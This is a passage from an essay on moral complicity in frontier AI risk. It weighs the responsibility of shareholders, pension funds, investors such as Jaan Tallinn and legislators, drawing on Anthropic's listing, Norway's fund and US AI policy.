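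The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) shows that investors' money is mainly for computing power and infrastructure. These account for nearly all of the roughly $895 billion of purchases and leases Anthropic has committed to. Of that total, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly less than the offering raised. Six technology companies, including chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, so some of the companies that fund frontier AI also supply its hardware.

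Gwen's purchase still helps a little. Investors pay more for new shares if they expect to resell them easily, and a high share price lets a company raise more money and pay its staff in shares.

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to the company's size. The Tech Portal says Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, one such list, after 15 trading days. A teacher whose pension follows that index might then own a few dollars' worth of the company without having decided anything about AI. By Lepora and Goodin's test, she is complicit only if it was worth her time to find out what she was contributing to, and checking a hundred companies for so small a stake probably isn't. The manager who chose the index for a million savers has less of an excuse, because their combined stake is much larger.

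Gwen chose her shares, and the company warns investors about the danger. Its prospectus has about 94 pages of risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. They include models that behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and an accident too costly for anyone to insure.

### Norway's pension fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil money and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The committee that proposed its ethical rules in 2003 argued that owning shares in a company likely to act very unethically can itself be complicity. Its reasons were that an investor aims to profit from the company, has a lasting connection with it and chose freely to invest. These reasons don't depend on whether the investor's money makes a difference, so the committee's view was closer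 to Kutz's than to Kagan's.

The fund's rules apply the idea of complicity to the companies as well. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) cover companies that "cause or contribute to" serious violations of fundamental ethical norms. The earlier rules used the same test.

Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, applied those earlier rules to the machinery maker Caterpillar in August 2025. The fund's Council on Ethics had found that Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The Council said Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent this use. Because more deliveries were due, it saw an unacceptable risk that the company would contribute to further violations. Norges Bank agreed and excluded Caterpillar, in which the fund had held about $2.1 billion of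 shares.

This is a causal view of the company's part, since Caterpillar counted as contributing through its customer's free choices, whether or not it shared the customer's aims. The Council also judged Caterpillar by the risk of future violations, so an AI company could in principle be excluded before its models had killed anyone. The Norwegian government's list of grounds for exclusion doesn't mention endangering humanity, but it ends with "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". A 2 percent chance of killing everyone would surely qualify if the evidence were good enough.

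The fund is unlikely to make such a decision soon. In November 2025 the government brought in interim rules, partly because it feared that the old ones would force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. Under the interim rules, the Council passes information to Norges Bank but no longer recommends exclusions, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*. The Council doesn't publish this information, so if it warned the bank about an AI company, the Norwegians whose money is at stake could not read the warning. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that an expert committee recommended in October 2026 that the bank take more responsibility for following up companies.

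### Investors who fear what they fund

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, although he fears the technology. He told the podcast Manifold that we may be heading for a future in which AI no longer needs humans. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he explained that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" and hoped to steer companies towards safety. By 2023 he thought the plan had failed. He complained of people who worry about the danger in private but avoid acting on it in public.

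The plan would have had another flaw even if the companies had behaved better. The investor whom Tallinn displaces can put his money elsewhere, just as the engineer whom Nora displaces can take her skills elsewhere. Suppose Tallinn invests $10 million in a company that would otherwise have got it from a venture capitalist, who then invests $4 million in a rival. The industry ends up with $4 million more than if Tallinn had stayed out, and the extra money goes to a company he trusts less.

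Tallinn has since described a different policy, which is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money without him and that he can give away more if he is richer. He also thinks the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is presumably when AI shares do best.

That last argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a million dollars spent on safety does three units of good if it advances quickly and one if it advances slowly. An investor can buy AI shares that will be worth $10 million in the first case and $1 million in the second, or an ordinary fund that will be worth $5.5 million in either case. Both investments are worth $5.5 million on average, but spending the proceeds on safety would do an average of 15.5 units of good with the AI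 shares and 11 with the fund.

However, the investor has to be able to sell in time. Tallinn admits that his policy works badly if the danger is close, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. Anthropic's listing helps, but most existing holders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and the largest may have to wait a year.

Another person who worries about AI turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he thought owning shares might bias his views and what he said about the company. Tallinn takes the point about approval seriously, but says it doesn't seem obvious that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. That is the right comparison for a consequentialist, but it is hard to check, since an investor can't see who joined or trusted the company partly because of his investment.

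Elon Musk gave another defence in 2014, when he said he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. This is a weaker reason than Tallinn's, because regulators and journalists can watch a company without funding it.

### Whether selling or voting does any good

If Gwen sells her shares, somebody else buys them, and the company has as much money as before. The only direct effect is on the share price. Suppose she sells $3,000 worth of shares in a company valued at $1.5 trillion, and the price falls in proportion, by two billionths. If the fall lasts until the company next sells $80 billion of new shares, the company raises $160 less. The true figure is probably much smaller, because other investors tend to buy when a share looks cheap. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate that selling shares for ethical reasons changes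 companies' cost of capital too little to affect their investment decisions.

So selling shares or refusing to buy new ones changes almost nothing. Anthropic increased its offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and still sold them above its announced price range, so another buyer would almost certainly have taken any one investor's place. The distinction between new and old shares therefore matters much more on a causal view than on a view that counts only the difference a person makes.

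A large investor might achieve more by explaining why it sold. When Norway's fund excludes a company, other funds can read its reasons and do the same. Gwen has no such audience, but she might persuade a few friends, and selling would remove her financial reason to hope the company wins the race.

Instead of selling, she could stay and vote for restraint, which can work at some companies. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned only about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded other shareholders to elect three directors over the company's objections. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so they could outvote Gwen even if every other shareholder joined her.

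Under the same arrangement, shareholders who want the company to go faster can't outvote the founders. According to Hindustan Times, Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. The founders' control protects that promise only as long as he means it, because the public shareholders can't hold him to it if he changes his mind.

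Gwen could do more in court than at the annual meeting. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public good. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of its stock sue to enforce that duty. About 700 people with $3,000 each would be enough. They would probably lose, since judges give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance, but they might make the company explain its decisions.

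Investors have the most power before they hand over their money. Sam Altman has put off OpenAI's listing until 2027, calling September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). Large funds that want restraint could say now that they will buy shares only if an independent body can halt a dangerous training run.

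### Why an official answers for what he permits

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson rejected two common solutions to the problem of many hands in government. One is to blame whoever is at the top, but that person may have known nothing about the decision. The other is to blame the government as a whole, but that lets each official avoid individual responsibility.

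Thompson instead held officials personally responsible when their acts or omissions were among the causes of a result and they could not plead ignorance or compulsion. On this view, officials can't excuse themselves merely by saying that others contributed to the decision, or that someone else would have done the same.

Thompson includes omissions, which matters for legislators. A tourist who reads on the beach while a swimmer drowns unnoticed has done nothing wrong, but a lifeguard who does the same has done wrong, because she accepted the job of watching and the swimmers relied on her. Legislators accept a similar job. Citizens can't inspect a frontier model themselves, so they rely on officials to make somebody do it. Walter can therefore be answerable for permitting a risk he did nothing to create.

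Nora would stop adding to the risk if she resigned, but he would be abandoning people he is responsible for protecting. He can summon experts and demand documents, so ignorance is a worse excuse for him than for her. He can also help pass a law that binds every company in the country at once. Nora's company says it can't slow down alone, and such a law would remove much of that excuse.

On the other hand, Walter has to weigh safety against jobs, liberty and national defence on the public's behalf. He may have opposed the bill because he thought it was badly written and hoped for a better one. A lifeguard has no comparable reason to let someone drown. To judge Walter, we need to know his reasons as well as his vote.

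### What officials did and why

The US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium covered many kinds of AI law, including frontier safety laws like the one California passed that autumn. As many as 48 of the 99 senators could have switched sides without changing the result, so no single vote decided it. If we still give each of them some credit for keeping state laws possible, we can't excuse Walter on the grounds that his bill would have failed without him.

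The count is also weak evidence of what the senators thought. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed removing the moratorium, said it could let large technology companies continue to exploit children, artists and conservatives. Ted Cruz, its main champion, had argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it, and that heavy regulation would hinder that. He voted with Blackburn once the moratorium was clearly going to lose.

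Officials can also stop a bill without voting on it. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. By Thompson's test, the people who wrote the letter share responsibility for the bill's failure if the letter helped cause it, as do the senators who gave in to the pressure.

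Competition with China is the most serious reason officials give for restraining AI companies so little. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" by Chinese AI. This is the same no-difference excuse that Nora makes by pointing to her colleagues and her company makes by pointing to its rivals.

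As with the companies, the excuse that a rival would carry on anyway is good only if that is true and the rival would be much more dangerous. A government that relies on it should be offering China a limit that both sides can verify. The excuse is also a much stronger argument against a pause than against a bill like Utah's, which called for the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It is hard to see how those requirements could cause American companies to lose the race to China.

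On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

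The accord may do some good, since an auditor could find faults that a company had missed, but companies are free to ignore the findings. The accord also makes it harder for officials to claim they didn't know superintelligence might be dangerous, because they signed an agreement about controlling it. If a company breaks the accord and people die, those who chose not to make it legally binding will have to explain why they thought a promise was enough.

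### How much falls on customers and citizens

Thompson asks who is to blame for what governments do. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, ask who should guide AI from now on, and borrow five principles from debates about climate change:

- Effectiveness and ability both point mainly to big companies, international organisations and rich governments.
- Desert, which they base on who creates the risks and possible benefits, points to companies, governments and people who work with AI.
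- Equality favours involving more people, especially from groups with little say now.
- Need, which they take to mean vulnerability to AI's effects, gives individuals some responsibility too.

Persson and Hedlund argue that responsibility should come with influence, since it makes little sense to tell someone that a matter is her responsibility but that she has no say in it. This is their answer to the concern that it may seem unfair to give vulnerable people more to do. People who can't yet do much may need help to learn about AI, and those who can help them have a duty to. The argument supports including the public in decisions about AI, but it gives little reason to blame people who were never included.

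Customers already have some influence, because they pay the company. A person who subscribes to a chatbot for $20 a month gives its maker $240 a year, whereas Gwen gave it nothing when she bought her shares. If funding a company is what makes someone complicit, many people who would never buy AI shares are more complicit than she is. But customers can easily cancel a subscription, and by switching to a more careful company, they reward caution.

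Citizens' votes may matter more than their subscriptions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections, which found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. Some of them were probably thinking about their electricity bills rather than the risk of extinction. Still, someone may ask Walter about his vote.

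### The shareholder and the legislator under the four views

The four views put Gwen and Walter in quite different positions:

| | Gwen, who bought shares from another investor | Walter, who voted against the safety bill |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part is enough | She probably doesn't take part in the training run, though someone who bought new shares to support it might | He helped to defeat the bill and answers for its defeat |
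| An accomplice must contribute causally | She contributes very slightly, through the share price | His vote is among the causes of the defeat, and so of any harm that the tests would have prevented |
| Only the difference one makes counts | She may keep the shares, especially if she gives away the profits | It depends on how likely his vote was to matter when he cast it |
| Such work must be refused whatever good it does | She should sell if the rule covers supporting the company as well as working for it | The rule doesn't clearly apply to him |

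For Kutz, the group that matters in Walter's case is the legislators who voted no. Some may have been worried about China and others about a donor, but they all intended to defeat the bill. The size of their majority doesn't excuse Walter any more than the extra aircraft excused the crewmen at Dresden. He didn't take part in the training run, however, so he is answerable only for leaving the public unprotected.

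A consequentialist could judge Walter more harshly than almost any shareholder. Suppose that before the vote he had a 1 in 200 chance of deciding the result, and that the tests would have cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 800,000 expected deaths. Voting for the bill would then have averted 4,000 deaths on average, whereas Gwen would have cost the company at most $160 by selling her shares. If Walter knew that the bill would lose by ten votes or more, the only remaining reason to support it was that a narrower defeat might have encouraged its supporters.

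The fourth view is the most lenient toward Walter, though it may be the strictest toward Nora. A deontological bar forbids certain actions, and Walter only allowed others to take them. Supporters of this view could add a rule that officials must never let anyone endanger the public without its consent. But Walter would break that rule by voting for any ordinary speed limit, so they would still have to say how large a risk is too large.
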